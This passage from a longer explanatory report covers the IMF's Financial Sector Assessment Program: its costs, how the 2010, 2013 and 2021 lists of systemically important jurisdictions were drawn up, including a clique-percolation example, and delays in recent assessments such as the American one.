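Joint work in which officials run the IMF's code is even more restrictive, and Canada used a variant of it for households. The Bank of Canada has access to household surveys, credit records and tax data that the IMF team was not allowed to see. The two worked on the scenario together, the Bank ran its own model of household debt, and the team used the resulting default estimates as a reference for its own. This arrangement avoids the confidentiality problem, but the team cannot check the underlying records for mistakes.

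Some information is unavailable because nobody has assembled it. Several agencies may each hold part of the records of individual transactions, and the combined files can be too large to merge, which makes it hard to trace how trouble would spread between markets. In Canada, the IMF team called the borrowing of foreign hedge funds "a significant data blind spot". It had too little data on small businesses to measure their weaknesses, and the mortgage records left out loans that Canadian banks had made abroad. The team also had no information on how far banks had protected themselves against market losses. It assumed that this protection would fail completely, so the missing data probably made the test harsher.

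### What an assessment costs

The program takes up about 2.5 to 3 percent of the IMF's direct spending, according to the IMF's 2021 review, though the yearly share ranged from 1.8 percent in the 2015 financial year to 3.2 percent in 2017, and was 3.0 percent in 2019. At the time, this paid for 12 to 14 assessments a year.

Assessments of the 29 jurisdictions then on the mandatory list took an average of 4.1 staff-years each, compared with 1.5 for other countries. The difference comes from the size and complexity of their financial systems, since compulsory assessments take no more staff time than voluntary ones once staff adjust for those factors. Assessments of countries with several supervisory agencies, such as Canada, take more staff time than those of countries with one. In 2018 the IMF set a ceiling of six staff-years for each mandatory assessment.

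In the IMF's survey, the median authority estimated that an assessment took about one year of one person's time, though the figure was higher for countries on the mandatory list. Authorities spent around 60 percent of this effort on the review of supervision and 25 percent on risk analysis. These estimates cover only the authorities' own work, not that of firms such as the Canadian pension plans that supplied data.

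Most authorities seem to think the effort is worthwhile. When the IMF asked what made the program useful to their country, 89 percent chose independent evaluation. But most respondents were central banks and supervisors. Assessors often recommend giving supervisors more money and independence, so these respondents have something to gain, and finance ministries might have answered differently.

ONBC (2025), the annual report of the office that represents the Nordic and Baltic countries at the IMF, lists another review of the program as in progress. That review may include newer cost figures.

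## How the first list of 25 was drawn up in 2010

A jurisdiction must undergo an assessment only if the IMF considers its financial sector systemically important, meaning that trouble there could seriously harm other countries. In 2010, IMF staff compared 191 jurisdictions by the size of their financial sectors and the strength of their links abroad. The 25 with the most important sectors went on the list.

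### The 2009 framework

The criteria came from work on a narrower problem. In April 2009 the G20 leaders asked for guidance on how national authorities could tell whether a bank, a market or a type of financial instrument was systemically important. The IMF, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the FSB responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). Most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic importance at the time, so the guidance began with one.

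A systemic event was defined as a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. A fall in share prices qualifies if it weakens banks so much that they cut their lending, but not if it only makes households poorer, however large their losses.

The guidance has three main criteria. Size is the volume of financial services that a firm or market provides. Substitutability is how far others could provide the same services if it failed. A clearing house, which settles trades between other firms, can be vital even if it has borrowed little, because no one else can take over its work at short notice. Interconnectedness is the number and value of the links through which one firm's distress can spread to others.

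The staff suggested grading a firm or market on each criterion from A, for highly significant, to E, for negligible. Authorities could also consider weaknesses such as heavy borrowing or reliance on short-term funding, but only as contributing factors.

IMF, BIS and FSB staff opposed calculating systemic importance mechanically. In a slump, the failure of even a minor firm can start a general panic, so the same firm may matter more in one year than in another. A sharp line between systemic firms and the rest could miss real threats, and relying too much on numerical methods could create "a false sense of precision".

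Less than a year later, the IMF separated the countries that had to be assessed from those that did not. It had little choice, because governments need to know whether an assessment is compulsory, and they could not tell that from a grade of C.

### From firms to countries

IMF staff proposed the compulsory assessments in August 2010 in *Integrating Stability Assessments Under the Financial Sector Assessment Program into Article IV*. They adapted the framework by treating each country's financial sector as one component of a world system. They kept size and interconnectedness as criteria but dropped substitutability.

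The IMF staff explained that it is hard to measure how unique a firm or market is, and that substitutability may not be a relevant concept for an entire financial sector. This seems right for ordinary lending. Most households and small companies borrow at home, so almost any country's financial sector would be hard for its own residents to replace, and substitutability would barely distinguish one country from another. The argument is weaker for specialized services that a country sells abroad. If a small country hosts a clearing house that its neighbors depend on, a method based only on size and links could underrate that country's importance.

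Size was the main component of the new definition, and staff measured it in three ways:

- relative to the country's own output, to show how much the sector matters at home;
- as an absolute amount, to show how much it matters to the world;
- as an amount scaled by the country's share of world output.

Staff presumably scaled by multiplying by each country's share of world output, since dividing by it would put countries in exactly the same order as the ratio to their own output. If so, large economies rank higher on the scaled measure, while small financial centers rank higher on the ratio to output. Iceland's banks were enormous relative to its economy, but Iceland is not on the list, presumably because its financial sector was tiny by world standards.

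Staff called interconnectedness "an important complementary measure". They assessed it using network analysis, which accounts for the pattern of links between countries as well as their total value.

The calculation had three stages and gave each jurisdiction a composite rank. It covered the 187 countries that were then IMF members and the four territories that have their own consultations. All the figures were for 2008 and came mainly from the BIS, the IMF's economic databases and its survey of cross-border holdings of securities, and United Nations data on foreign direct investment.

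### A worked example

A large financial sector can rank below a smaller one that has more links abroad. The countries, figures, formulas and weights in the example below are invented. On each measure, the country with the higher figure scores 100 and the other gets a proportional score.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sector | $50 trillion | $20 trillion |
| National output | $20 trillion | $2 trillion |
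| Links with other countries | $6 trillion | $15 trillion |
| Score for absolute size | 100 | 40 |
| Score for size relative to own output | 25 | 100 |
| Score for size multiplied by share of world output | 100 | 4 |
| Average size score | 75 | 48 |
| Score for links | 40 | 100 |
| Composite (60 percent size, 40 percent links) | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Country A scores much higher on size, but Country B has the higher composite score because of its links. The ranking depends on the weights, and Country A would lead by 64.5 to 63.6 if size counted for 70 percent and links for 30 percent.

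In the actual ranking, the United Kingdom came first overall. The United States came first in size but third overall because it had relatively fewer connections with other countries.

The United States ranked only third, two years after a crisis that began with American mortgages. One possible reason is that the 2010 method did not cover the harm a country can do to others without having especially large financial ties to them, for example when a fall in its share prices spreads to other markets. The order within the list had no practical effect, because every jurisdiction on it had the same obligation.

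### The 25 jurisdictions

The table separates the 20 jurisdictions that had already promised regular assessments, as members of the G20 or the FSB, from the five that had not.

| Group | Jurisdictions on the 2010 list |
|---|---|
| G20 members (15) | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States |
| FSB members outside the G20 (5) | Hong Kong, Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland |
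| Others (5) | Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg, Sweden |

Together the 25 accounted for almost 90 percent of the global financial system and 80 percent of world economic activity, according to the IMF (2010). The average listed jurisdiction had roughly 50 times as large a share of the financial system as the average of the 166 left out.

Four of the 19 countries in the G20 were not on the list: Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They had made the same promise as the other members but were not required to keep it. Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa have since taken part voluntarily and regularly, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*.

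*Top 25 Financial Sectors to Get Mandatory IMF Check-Up*, the IMF's news article about the decision, said that the criteria "do not reflect a country's broader economic or political importance". The four omissions and the inclusion of Luxembourg fit that description. But it is not quite accurate about economic importance, because one of the size measures took account of a country's share of world output.

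### Links within the euro area

Nine of the 25 used the euro in 2010. Several of them ranked high because their financial sectors had so many links with other countries, most of them with each other. Staff chose to count a loan from a bank in Frankfurt to a company in Paris as foreign, like a loan from London to New York, rather than as domestic, like one from New York to California.

The IMF staff had three main reasons. Losses on such loans could destabilize individual countries as well as the euro area. National authorities still had considerable independence in their financial policies. And Europe had no comprehensive arrangements for dealing with failing cross-border banks. Staff also noted that the IMF still held separate consultations and FSAP reviews with each euro country.

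Ireland's experience supports the staff's choice to treat euro area countries separately, because the Irish state had to pay for the rescue of its own banks. Treating the euro area as a single country would have hidden the fact that responsibility for such losses stopped at national borders.

The choice to count links between euro countries probably affected who was on the list. France and Germany would have qualified on almost any measure of size, but some smaller euro countries, most likely Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, might have dropped out if staff had ignored those links. These four were also among the five jurisdictions on the list that had not already promised regular assessments, so the choice may have mattered most for countries to which the obligation was new.

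Staff said the IMF could reconsider the matter as European regulation became more integrated. Their argument about national independence has since weakened, as euro area institutions have taken over much of the work.

### Using only data that every member had

Staff applied the same criteria to all 191 jurisdictions, so they could use only data that existed for all of them. The richest countries publish far more about their banks and markets than the poorest do, but staff could not have used figures available for only 30 countries to rank the other 161.

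The 2010 method gave only a coarse picture of how financial trouble spreads. IMF, BIS and FSB staff had already pointed to gaps in the data on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) and on what financial firms owed each other. Standard indicators also tended to miss unregulated firms. According to the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2013), a record of a later Board meeting, the method judged systemic importance by size and cross-border banking links. At that meeting, Directors were still asking for better data on clearing houses, hedge funds and unregulated parts of the financial system. A country that mattered mainly because of its investment funds or derivatives markets could therefore have ranked too low in 2010.

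The data were also two years old when the Board met. This probably made little difference for the largest financial sectors, which do not shrink enough in two years to leave the top group. It could have mattered more for jurisdictions near the cut-off, particularly because 2008 was an unusual year for banks.

### Where the line fell

Systemic importance is a matter of degree, so the concept gives no reason to list 25 countries rather than 20 or 40. The 2009 guidance had suggested that authorities could set a threshold by judgment or look for natural clusters in the scores.

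The best case for a short list is that it covered almost 90 percent of the financial system, so even doubling the number of countries could have added little more than ten percentage points. But coverage measures only size. A small financial center with many foreign links would add almost nothing to it, yet its failure could cause serious trouble abroad.

A longer list would also have been much more work. Assessing 25 jurisdictions every five years takes five assessments a year, while assessing all 191 would take about 38. The IMF conducted only 14 to 16 a year, including voluntary ones, in the period before its *Review of the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2014). In 2010 the directors insisted that countries outside the list should not lose access to voluntary assessments, which was a reason to keep the list short.

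At about the same time, the FSB ranked more than 200 territories for a separate round of evaluations and gave priority to about 60, including all 24 of its own member jurisdictions. It said that it had weighed the wish to evaluate many jurisdictions against the limited number it could complete in 2010 and 2011, and that its ranking was not designed to identify systemically important financial systems. If the IMF had used a list of 60, a five-year cycle would have required 12 mandatory assessments a year, leaving very little room for jurisdictions that volunteered.

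### Three principles and who decides

According to the IMF, the 2010 decision set three principles for the method: relevance, transparency and even-handedness. The decision does not define them, but the way staff built the ranking suggests what they mean. Relevance requires criteria that reflect how badly a financial sector's troubles could hurt others, since that is the reason for making assessments compulsory. Transparency requires the IMF to explain the criteria and the data, so that a government can see why it is on the list. Even-handedness requires the IMF to apply the same criteria to every member, whether or not it is powerful.

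These principles can conflict. More detailed data would have made the ranking more relevant, but staff could not have used them for every country. Transparency also carried a risk, at least when applied to firms. The 2009 guidance warned that a bank that knew the exact criteria might reorganize itself to avoid stricter rules, or try to qualify as systemically important in the hope of a rescue. Countries have much less scope for this, since a government is unlikely to shrink its banking industry to avoid an IMF assessment.

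According to the IMF, most directors considered the criteria relevant, clear and transparent, though a few wanted them to cover a sector's vulnerability as well as its size. Directors also expected the IMF to review the criteria periodically as markets changed and methods improved.

The Managing Director chooses the countries, and the directors are only consulted. In September 2010 they "took note" of the list rather than approving it.

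This division of labor makes it harder for governments to bargain over individual names. A country that wants to be left off has to challenge criteria that apply to everyone, or show that its own data are wrong. The protection is only partial, because staff presented the criteria and the resulting 25 names in the same August paper, so Directors knew which countries the method would select before they agreed to it.

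The Managing Director cannot choose freely either, because the decision ties the choice to the method that staff described to the Board. In practice the numbers seem to have determined the choice, since some directors were asking in 2013 for the method to "leave some room for judgment".

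## How the list grew to 29 and then 47

On December 6, 2013, the Executive Board replaced the 2010 index with a method for finding tightly connected groups of countries. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland joined the list, bringing it to 29 jurisdictions. In May 2021 the Board kept the method with small changes but added a second, lower cut-off. That brought the list to 47, of which 32 are due for assessment every five years and 15 every ten.

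### Why the Board replaced the index

By the end of 2013, 24 of the original 25 jurisdictions had undergone their first mandatory assessment or would soon do so, according to *IMF Broadens Financial Surveillance*. The Board could also draw on the lessons of the 2008 global crisis and the European debt crisis that followed. The 2010 index had relied on size and cross-border banking links (IMF 2014), but in both crises losses had also spread through other channels. For example, a pension fund that holds a foreign government's bonds loses money if that government cannot repay them, even if no bank has lent across the border.

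Trouble can also spread between countries with few direct dealings. When bank shares collapse in one market, investors may sell bank shares in another because they suspect the same weakness there or need cash. The IMF calls this price contagion, and the 2010 index did not include it.

Staff presented their update to the Board in the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments Under the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2013). The old index combined its measures into one score, so a country with heavy links of one kind could fall below the cutoff because it scored low on everything else. Under the new method, heavy links of one kind are enough to put a country on the list.

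### How clique percolation works

In network analysis, a clique is a group in which every member has a link to every other. Clique percolation is a standard technique for finding cliques that overlap enough to form a larger cluster. Applying it to several financial networks at once was new, according to the IMF. Staff used four:

- bank claims, which are mostly loans from banks in one country to borrowers in another, with data from the Bank for International Settlements;
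- holdings of foreign debt securities, from the IMF's survey of cross-border investment;
- holdings of foreign shares, from the same survey;
- the correlation between returns on national stock markets.

The first three networks consist of direct financial ties. The fourth is a rough measure of price contagion.

For each network, staff first weight every link by size, so that a loan between two large economies counts for more than an equal loan between two small ones. They then drop all links weaker than a chosen threshold. Among the remaining links, they look for cliques, because a shock to any member of a clique can reach all the others directly. They combine these cliques into what they call the core of the network.

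This example shows how the steps fit together, using six invented countries, invented figures and an invented weighting formula. The formula multiplies the claims between two countries (in trillions of dollars) by their combined percentage share of the six countries' output. Countries A and B together produce 50 percent of the output and have claims of $0.6 trillion on each other, so their link has a strength of 0.6 × 50 = 30. Countries E and F have claims of the same value but together produce only 15 percent of the output, so their link has a strength of 9. The table gives the weighted strength of all 15 links.

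| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 22 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B | | 18 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| C | | | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| D | | | | 8 | 3 |
| E | | | | | 9 |

Suppose that a clique must have three members, and that two cliques merge if they have two members in common. (In the standard version of the technique, cliques merge when they share all but one of their members. The IMF's 2021 summary of the method does not specify the size of clique that staff used.)

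With a threshold of 10, only five links remain: A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D and C–D. They form two cliques, ABC and BCD. Both contain B and C, so they merge into a core of four countries. A and D are both in the core, although the link between them is too weak to meet the threshold.

| Threshold | Cliques of three | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ABC, BCD | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD, CDE | A, B, C, D, E |
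| 2.5 | the same five, plus BCE, BDE, DEF | all six |

Lowering the threshold to 5 admits E, because its links to both C and D now count. F's link with E is stronger than either of those links, but F stays out because it has only one link above the threshold and needs two to be in a clique of three. F joins when the threshold drops to 2.5 and its weak link with D also counts.

A country's position also depends on links between other countries. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the link between C and D weakens from 12 to 4. C, D and E no longer form a clique, so E drops out of the core, even though its own links have not changed. Staff intended this because they wanted to take account of how well connected a country's partners are, but it makes the result harder for a government to check. In 2010 a finance ministry could compare its own scores with those of other countries, but under clique percolation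 it needs data on the whole network. A few directors complained in 2013 that the new method was "somewhat complex and less transparent than the previous one".

In the last step, staff list every jurisdiction that is in the core of at least one of the four networks. Even with a threshold of 10 for bank claims, F would qualify if its stock market moved closely enough with those of two countries in the core of the correlation network. The list does not rank jurisdictions.

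### The four countries that joined in 2013

Denmark, Finland and Norway probably joined the list largely because of their links to one another and to Sweden, which had been on it since 2010. Several large banks operate across the whole Nordic region, and the IMF has tried to schedule the four countries' assessments close together because of their financial ties. A search for groups of countries that are all linked to one another is well suited to finding such a region. The 2010 index gave more weight to size, and none of the three would have scored highly on that measure.

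The IMF has not published a similar explanation for Poland, which may have been close to the cutoff. Poland was the only one of the 29 that did not meet the higher threshold when staff repeated the exercise in 2021.

Most directors thought the new method was a substantial improvement. They also liked that it still applied a rule to data and gave staff no discretion to add or remove a country. The directors who wanted more room for judgment worried about jurisdictions that fell outside the rule but could still endanger the global financial system.

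### The 2021 review

The next review began with discussions of its scope in March 2019 and ended on May 12, 2021. Staff first considered whether to keep clique percolation. Since the 2008 crisis, economists had developed several ways of estimating from share prices how much harm a bank's distress would do to others. Staff decided against using these for countries because share prices often diverge from other measures of credit risk, and two stock markets may move together only because their economies boom and slump at the same time.

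The objection is fair, but it also applies to part of the IMF's own method. Stock market correlation is only one of the four networks, but a country needs to be in the core of just one network to be listed. In principle, a country could therefore be on the list solely because its business cycle matches its neighbors'.

Staff also tested the list by applying the 2013 method to data for the end of 2019, and got much the same jurisdictions. They found this reassuring, but it is not strong evidence, because a method can consistently pick the wrong countries. In a better test, they selected jurisdictions using indicators like those the Financial Stability Board uses to identify the world's most important banks. Staff said the results gave them confidence in the list. However, both approaches rely on size and interconnectedness, so neither would reveal a danger largely unrelated to them.

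The Board accepted two small changes. Staff now average the data over the latest five years, so that one unusual year cannot put a country on the list or take it off. The 2010 exercise had used only 2008 figures.

Staff also changed how they weighted links. In 2013 they had weighted them partly by countries' exposure to derivatives, as a sign of how complex their financial sectors were. The Bank for International Settlements records a derivatives contract under the home country of the bank responsible for it, so a contract signed by a Spanish bank's subsidiary in Mexico counts toward Spain. The weights therefore favored the countries where big international banks have their headquarters, at the expense of emerging economies. Complexity was also not one of the two criteria in the 2010 decision. Staff now weight links only by national output, measured at purchasing power parity, which values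 goods and services at the same prices everywhere. This makes poorer countries' economies look larger than they do at market exchange rates.

### Two thresholds and two lists

In 2021 staff added a second set of thresholds, which were roughly half the first set for bank claims and an even smaller fraction of it for securities.

| Network | Threshold for the five-year list (percent) | Threshold for the ten-year list (percent) |
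|---|---|---|
| Bank claims | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| Debt securities | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Equities | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Stock market correlation | 3.00 | 2.10 |

The review does not define what these are percentages of. They presumably measure a link's strength after staff have weighted it by size. Those in the last row cannot be raw correlations, since almost any two stock markets have a correlation above 3 percent.

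Staff set the higher thresholds to keep the list at about 30 jurisdictions. They describe these thresholds as the IMF's "risk tolerance", but they did not start by deciding how much risk was acceptable. The method would have allowed any other target equally well, so the size of the list remains a policy choice, as it was in 2010.

The higher thresholds produced a list of 32. Greece, Indonesia, Portugal and Saudi Arabia joined it, and Poland left. Poland still met the lower thresholds, so it moved to the ten-year list along with 14 jurisdictions that had never been subject to the rule.

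| | Already on the 2013 list | New in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Every five years (32) | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States | Greece, Indonesia, Portugal, Saudi Arabia |
| Every ten years (15) | Poland | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Czech Republic, Hungary, Malaysia, New Zealand, Peru, Philippines, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, Thailand, United Arab Emirates |

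The 29 jurisdictions on the old list held 95.3 percent of the world's financial assets, so the 18 added could raise that share by less than five percentage points. Staff justified adding them by pointing to their links, which were weaker than those of the 32 but could still spread trouble to many other countries.

All 19 countries in the G20 are now on one of the two lists. The G20 promised that its members would be assessed every five years, but the IMF requires assessments of Argentina and South Africa only every ten.

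The change was modest for most of the newcomers. James Morsink, an IMF deputy director, told the Board that most of them already requested voluntary assessments, according to *Executive Board Minutes 21/46-1* (2022). Slovakia is an exception. Its previous assessment was in 2007, and the IMF's program page describes its latest as its first under the ten-year cycle.

### Is ten years too long?

Before the review, staff asked national authorities how often assessments should take place. The most popular answer, at 47 percent, was a combination of five- and ten-year intervals, while 41 percent preferred to keep a single five-year cycle. Support for the single cycle was higher among jurisdictions already on the list.

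Trabinski, Peter and Wehrle (2021), in *Statement by Mr. Trabinski, Mr. Peter, and Ms. Wehrle on FSAP Review*, wanted more than two assessment frequencies. They spoke for a group of countries that includes Switzerland and Poland. They thought that matching the interval more closely to the risk would have helped the IMF identify and prevent systemic trouble. They asked staff to monitor whether ten years was too long and suggested that seven or eight might be better. Poland was the only country whose interval the review had lengthened, so a shorter interval would have meant earlier assessments for at least one of the governments they represented.

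They have a good case on the substance. Ireland's property boom had lasted ten years by 2006, and a country on the ten-year list could have a boom that long without the IMF having to look closely at its banks. Annual Article IV consultations continue between assessments, but they are much less thorough, and the government can decline an assessment before the ten years are up.

At the Board meeting, the British representative, Ronicle, defended the five-year interval for the most important jurisdictions. He conceded that this schedule could feel burdensome, especially for countries with very large financial centers, like his own, and that the IMF's stress tests could seem to duplicate national ones. But he thought it was worthwhile because the 2008 crisis had caught everyone "asleep at the wheel".

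### Why some IMF pages give 33 instead of 32

The 2021 review and its table both give 32 jurisdictions in the upper group and 15 in the lower, for a total of 47. The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* page and its page on mandatory assessments give 33 and 15, which add up to 48, but both pages also give the total as 47. Neither page explains the discrepancy.

The extra one is most likely the euro area, whose common institutions have their own assessment. On its main program page, updated in July 2026, the IMF counts the euro area among the "economies with systemically important financial sectors" that it reviews every five years. It would make sense to include the euro area in a count of assessments but not of jurisdictions, since its most important members are already on the list.

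The figure of 33 could also come from adding the four newcomers to the old list of 29 without removing Poland. Poland would then be in both groups, and the number of different jurisdictions would still be 47. This arithmetic works, but only if the IMF made the same mistake on two pages. The euro area explanation requires no such mistake, and the program page supports it.

### Importance and vulnerability

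The list has never taken account of how likely a country is to have a crisis. A few directors wanted it to in 2010, and a few raised the matter again in 2013. Some were also concerned that the new method left out countries that had gone through banking or financial crises since 2008. The IMF did not name these countries in its summary of the meeting, but Cyprus, Greece, Iceland and Portugal all fit the description, and none was among the 29.

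In the 2021 review, staff compared systemic importance to loss given default, the amount a bank would lose if a borrower defaulted. Banks multiply this amount by the probability of default to calculate the expected loss on a loan. Staff said systemic importance similarly measures how much other countries would suffer if a financial sector got into trouble, regardless of how likely that is.

An example with invented figures shows what this leaves out. Suppose a crisis in a large financial center would cost the rest of the world $2 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening this year, so the expected cost is $20 billion. A crisis in a smaller country would cost others $100 billion and normally has a 5 percent chance, so the expected cost is $5 billion. If a property boom raises that chance to 30 percent, the expected cost rises to $30 billion, and the smaller country becomes the greater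 danger. Under its method, the IMF would still choose the large center, because the boom need not change the size or links of the smaller country's financial sector.

The IMF calls its approach "risk-based", which is only half accurate by this standard. Staff gave three reasons for leaving the other half out.

One was the time an assessment takes to prepare and carry out. In the years before the review, about 12 months passed on average between a government's formal request for a voluntary assessment and the start of work on its scope. The assessment itself can take another year or more, as Canada's did. If the IMF put a country on the list because of a boom, the Board might not see the findings until two years later, when the boom could well be over.

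Staff also thought a list that changed with the financial cycle would be hard to manage and explain. This concern is mainly about convenience, though governments need some notice before a team of specialists arrives.

The strongest reason to leave vulnerability out of the criteria is that naming a country as a high risk could frighten investors and help bring on a crisis. Being added to the current list means only that a country's financial sector is large and well connected, which is no cause for alarm. If the criteria included vulnerability, investors would treat every addition as a warning. The IMF does publish warnings in Article IV reports, as it did for Iceland in 2008, but there it can qualify them and describe the country's strengths, which it could not do in a list.

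Listing countries by vulnerability poses a further difficulty, which staff did not mention, because the IMF would have to recognize vulnerable countries before assessing them. After its favorable assessment of the Irish banks in 2006, it would have had little reason to put Ireland on such a list. The present criteria do not depend on anyone's judgment about where the next crisis will start, and Ireland qualified under them in 2010.

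The complaint about omitted countries is stronger for Greece. Its debt crisis seriously harmed other euro area members, so it showed a high loss given default as well as a high chance of default. A method that measures how far trouble can spread might have been expected to pick Greece in 2013. It may have left Greece out because foreign banks had by then written off or sold much of their lending to Greece, which would have weakened the links in the data. Greece and Portugal joined the five-year list in 2021, years after their crises ended. Cyprus and Iceland are still on neither list.

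Iceland is a more convincing example of the staff's position, because the world financial system could absorb the failure of its banks.

The IMF does consider vulnerability when it ranks requests for voluntary assessments, giving priority partly to countries with economic or financial weaknesses. In the staff's survey, 97 percent of national authorities considered this criterion relevant, compared with 89 percent for systemic importance. Staff apply the same priorities when a listed country asks for an assessment ahead of schedule. The IMF can therefore respond quickly to a country that knows it is at risk, but a government that doesn't want its property boom examined will not apply.

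### The review due by May 2026

During each five-yearly review, the Managing Director decides which financial sectors are systemically important, and the list stays the same until the next review. The Board completed the last review on May 12, 2021, so another was due by May 12, 2026.

The IMF planned to meet that date. Its *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2026 Work Program* (2025), which covers the year to April 2026, includes work on a "2026 Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) Review" in the Board's agenda. The review was meant to check what had come of the 2021 priorities, set new ones as the financial system changed, and help staff analyze financial risks in Article IV consultations. The IMF intended to coordinate it closely with a review of all its surveillance.

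A year later both reviews were still unfinished. The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2027 Work Program* (2026), which covers May 2026 to April 2027, lists them again. It says the Board "will also conclude" the FSAP review, but gives no more precise date. Unless the Board finished in the first twelve days of May, it missed its deadline.

The IMF does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026. Its program page still described the five- and ten-year cycles in July, and its page on mandatory assessments still presented the 2021 review as the latest in October. The list of 47 jurisdictions and the 2021 thresholds therefore seem to remain in force.

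A delay would not be unusual, since the Board completed the previous review almost two and a half years late.

The 2021 selection used averages for the five years to 2019, so the data behind the list become more outdated the longer the review takes. Russia, for example, is on the five-year list because of financial links it had before 2022, many of which Western sanctions have since cut. With newer data, it might move to the lower list or drop off altogether, and other countries have no doubt become more important. The IMF did not mention the list in the aims it set for the review in 2025, but the decision requires it to examine the criteria at each review and revise them if necessary.

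## Whether the largest financial powers have been assessed on schedule

The largest financial powers have each had at least two stability assessments since 2010, but the most recent ones mostly came six to eight years after the previous ones instead of five. In April 2026 the IMF was still calling the next American assessment "upcoming", and Russia has had none since 2016. No government on the mandatory list appears to have refused an assessment outright.

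### The record since 2010

The first round went quickly, and by January 2014 all but one of the 25 jurisdictions had completed it or were about to. This makes the new rule look somewhat more effective than it was, since most of them had already promised regular assessments. The IMF does not seem to publish a completion rate for later rounds, so the best evidence is the dates of individual reports.

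| Jurisdiction | Stability reports since 2010 | Years between the last two |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2010, 2015, 2020 | 5 (next one pending) |
| China | 2011, 2017, 2025 (scheduled) | 8 |
| Euro area | 2013 (as part of a review of the whole European Union), 2018, 2025 | 7 |
| Japan | 2012, 2017, 2024 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 2011, 2016, 2022 | 6 |
| India | 2013, 2017, 2025 | 8 |
| Russia | 2011, 2016 | 5 (none since) |

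Counting in calendar years exaggerates some of the gaps. India's 2017 report came out in December and the next in early 2025, so the interval was a little over seven years, not eight. The intervals have still lengthened. Up to 2018 these jurisdictions had an assessment every four to six years, but for the six that have since had a third, the last interval averages almost seven.

That is no faster than the old voluntary program, whose average interval the IMF put at six to seven years. That average makes the voluntary program look a little faster than it was, because it covered only countries that had a second assessment. The pandemic also caused much of the delay. Missions stopped traveling in 2020, and the IMF extended the deadlines for Article IV consultations.

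The IMF's own capacity may also be part of the explanation. Assessing 32 jurisdictions and the euro area every five years, and another 15 every ten, takes about eight assessments a year. But the IMF (2022) scheduled seven for 2022: Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom from the five-year list, and South Africa from the ten-year list. The 2025 schedule on the IMF's program page also has seven: Canada, China, the euro area, France, India, Switzerland and Slovakia. At six a year, a full round of the five-year assessments would take five and a half years, even without delays. Two years are a small sample, but they suggest that the IMF schedules slightly fewer assessments than its own rule requires.

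Some smaller jurisdictions have kept to the schedule better than the large ones. Slovakia's 2025 assessment came 18 years after its previous one, but under the ten-year rule it had until at least 2031. The assessment had much to cover, because Slovakia's supervisors had adopted new European rules on failing banks since 2007 and the IMF saw signs that property was overvalued. Colombia is also on the ten-year list, but it asked for an assessment in 2022, a year after the list appeared, and the IMF counted it as voluntary.

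In 2026 the IMF issued reports on Austria, Italy and Portugal. The previous reports on Austria and Italy were from 2020. Portugal joined the list of jurisdictions that must be assessed every five years in May 2021, so its first deadline fell after May 2026 and its report was on time.

### The United States

The last American assessment dates from 2020, though the IMF also calls it the 2019 FSAP, presumably because much of the work took place that year. Much has changed since then. Several mid-sized banks failed in 2023, partly because of weak supervision. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that companies promise to redeem for dollars. Regulators have lowered the largest banks' capital requirements by what they estimate is about $13 billion in total. Nonbank financial firms now have assets worth more than three times the country's annual output and are closely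 tied to the banks.

The IMF's *United States 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), which the Executive Board considered on April 1, 2026, covers all of these weak spots. Staff judged systemic financial risks to be moderate but left a more detailed examination of them to the "upcoming" FSAP.

The consultation could not have done that work. Its team of twelve held discussions with government agencies for two weeks. The members came from the IMF's regional, fiscal, research and strategy departments, and none came from the Monetary and Capital Markets Department, which runs FSAP reviews. Canada, with a far smaller financial system, had a team of 19 specialists and three rounds of missions.

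It is hard to say when the American assessment is due because the two dates that determine it fall very close together. The new report is due by the deadline for the first consultation after the fifth anniversary of the Board's discussion of the last one. That discussion took place in mid-2020, so the anniversary came in mid-2025. American consultations follow a 12-month cycle, and the previous one ended in mid-2024, so the next deadline was also in mid-2025.

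If the consultation deadline fell just after the anniversary, the assessment was due in 2025 and is now more than a year late. If it fell just before, the assessment is due by the following consultation deadline. The IMF seems to have held no US consultation in 2025, since staff compare conditions with those of 2024 in the 2026 report. The Board did not finish the next consultation until April 2026, so the following deadline is in the spring of 2027. In this second case, a late consultation also delays the assessment, which would have been due in mid-2026 had the Board finished the consultation on time in 2025.

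On either reading, the United States could not appear on the IMF's public list of late assessments before 2027, because the IMF names a country only once its assessment is 18 months overdue.

The IMF has not given a reason for the timing. The simplest guess is that the assessment was delayed along with the consultation. A new administration took office in January 2025 and began rewriting financial regulations, and a long government shutdown followed that autumn. Assessors might reasonably prefer to wait until the rules are settled, although American financial regulation changes often.

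The delay may also be due to a separate review of American controls on money laundering by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. That review was due to finish in October 2026. IMF staff mention it together with the "forthcoming" FSAP, and they postponed their own comments on money laundering controls to avoid duplicating the work. But money laundering is a small part of a stability assessment, so the review would explain a short delay at most.

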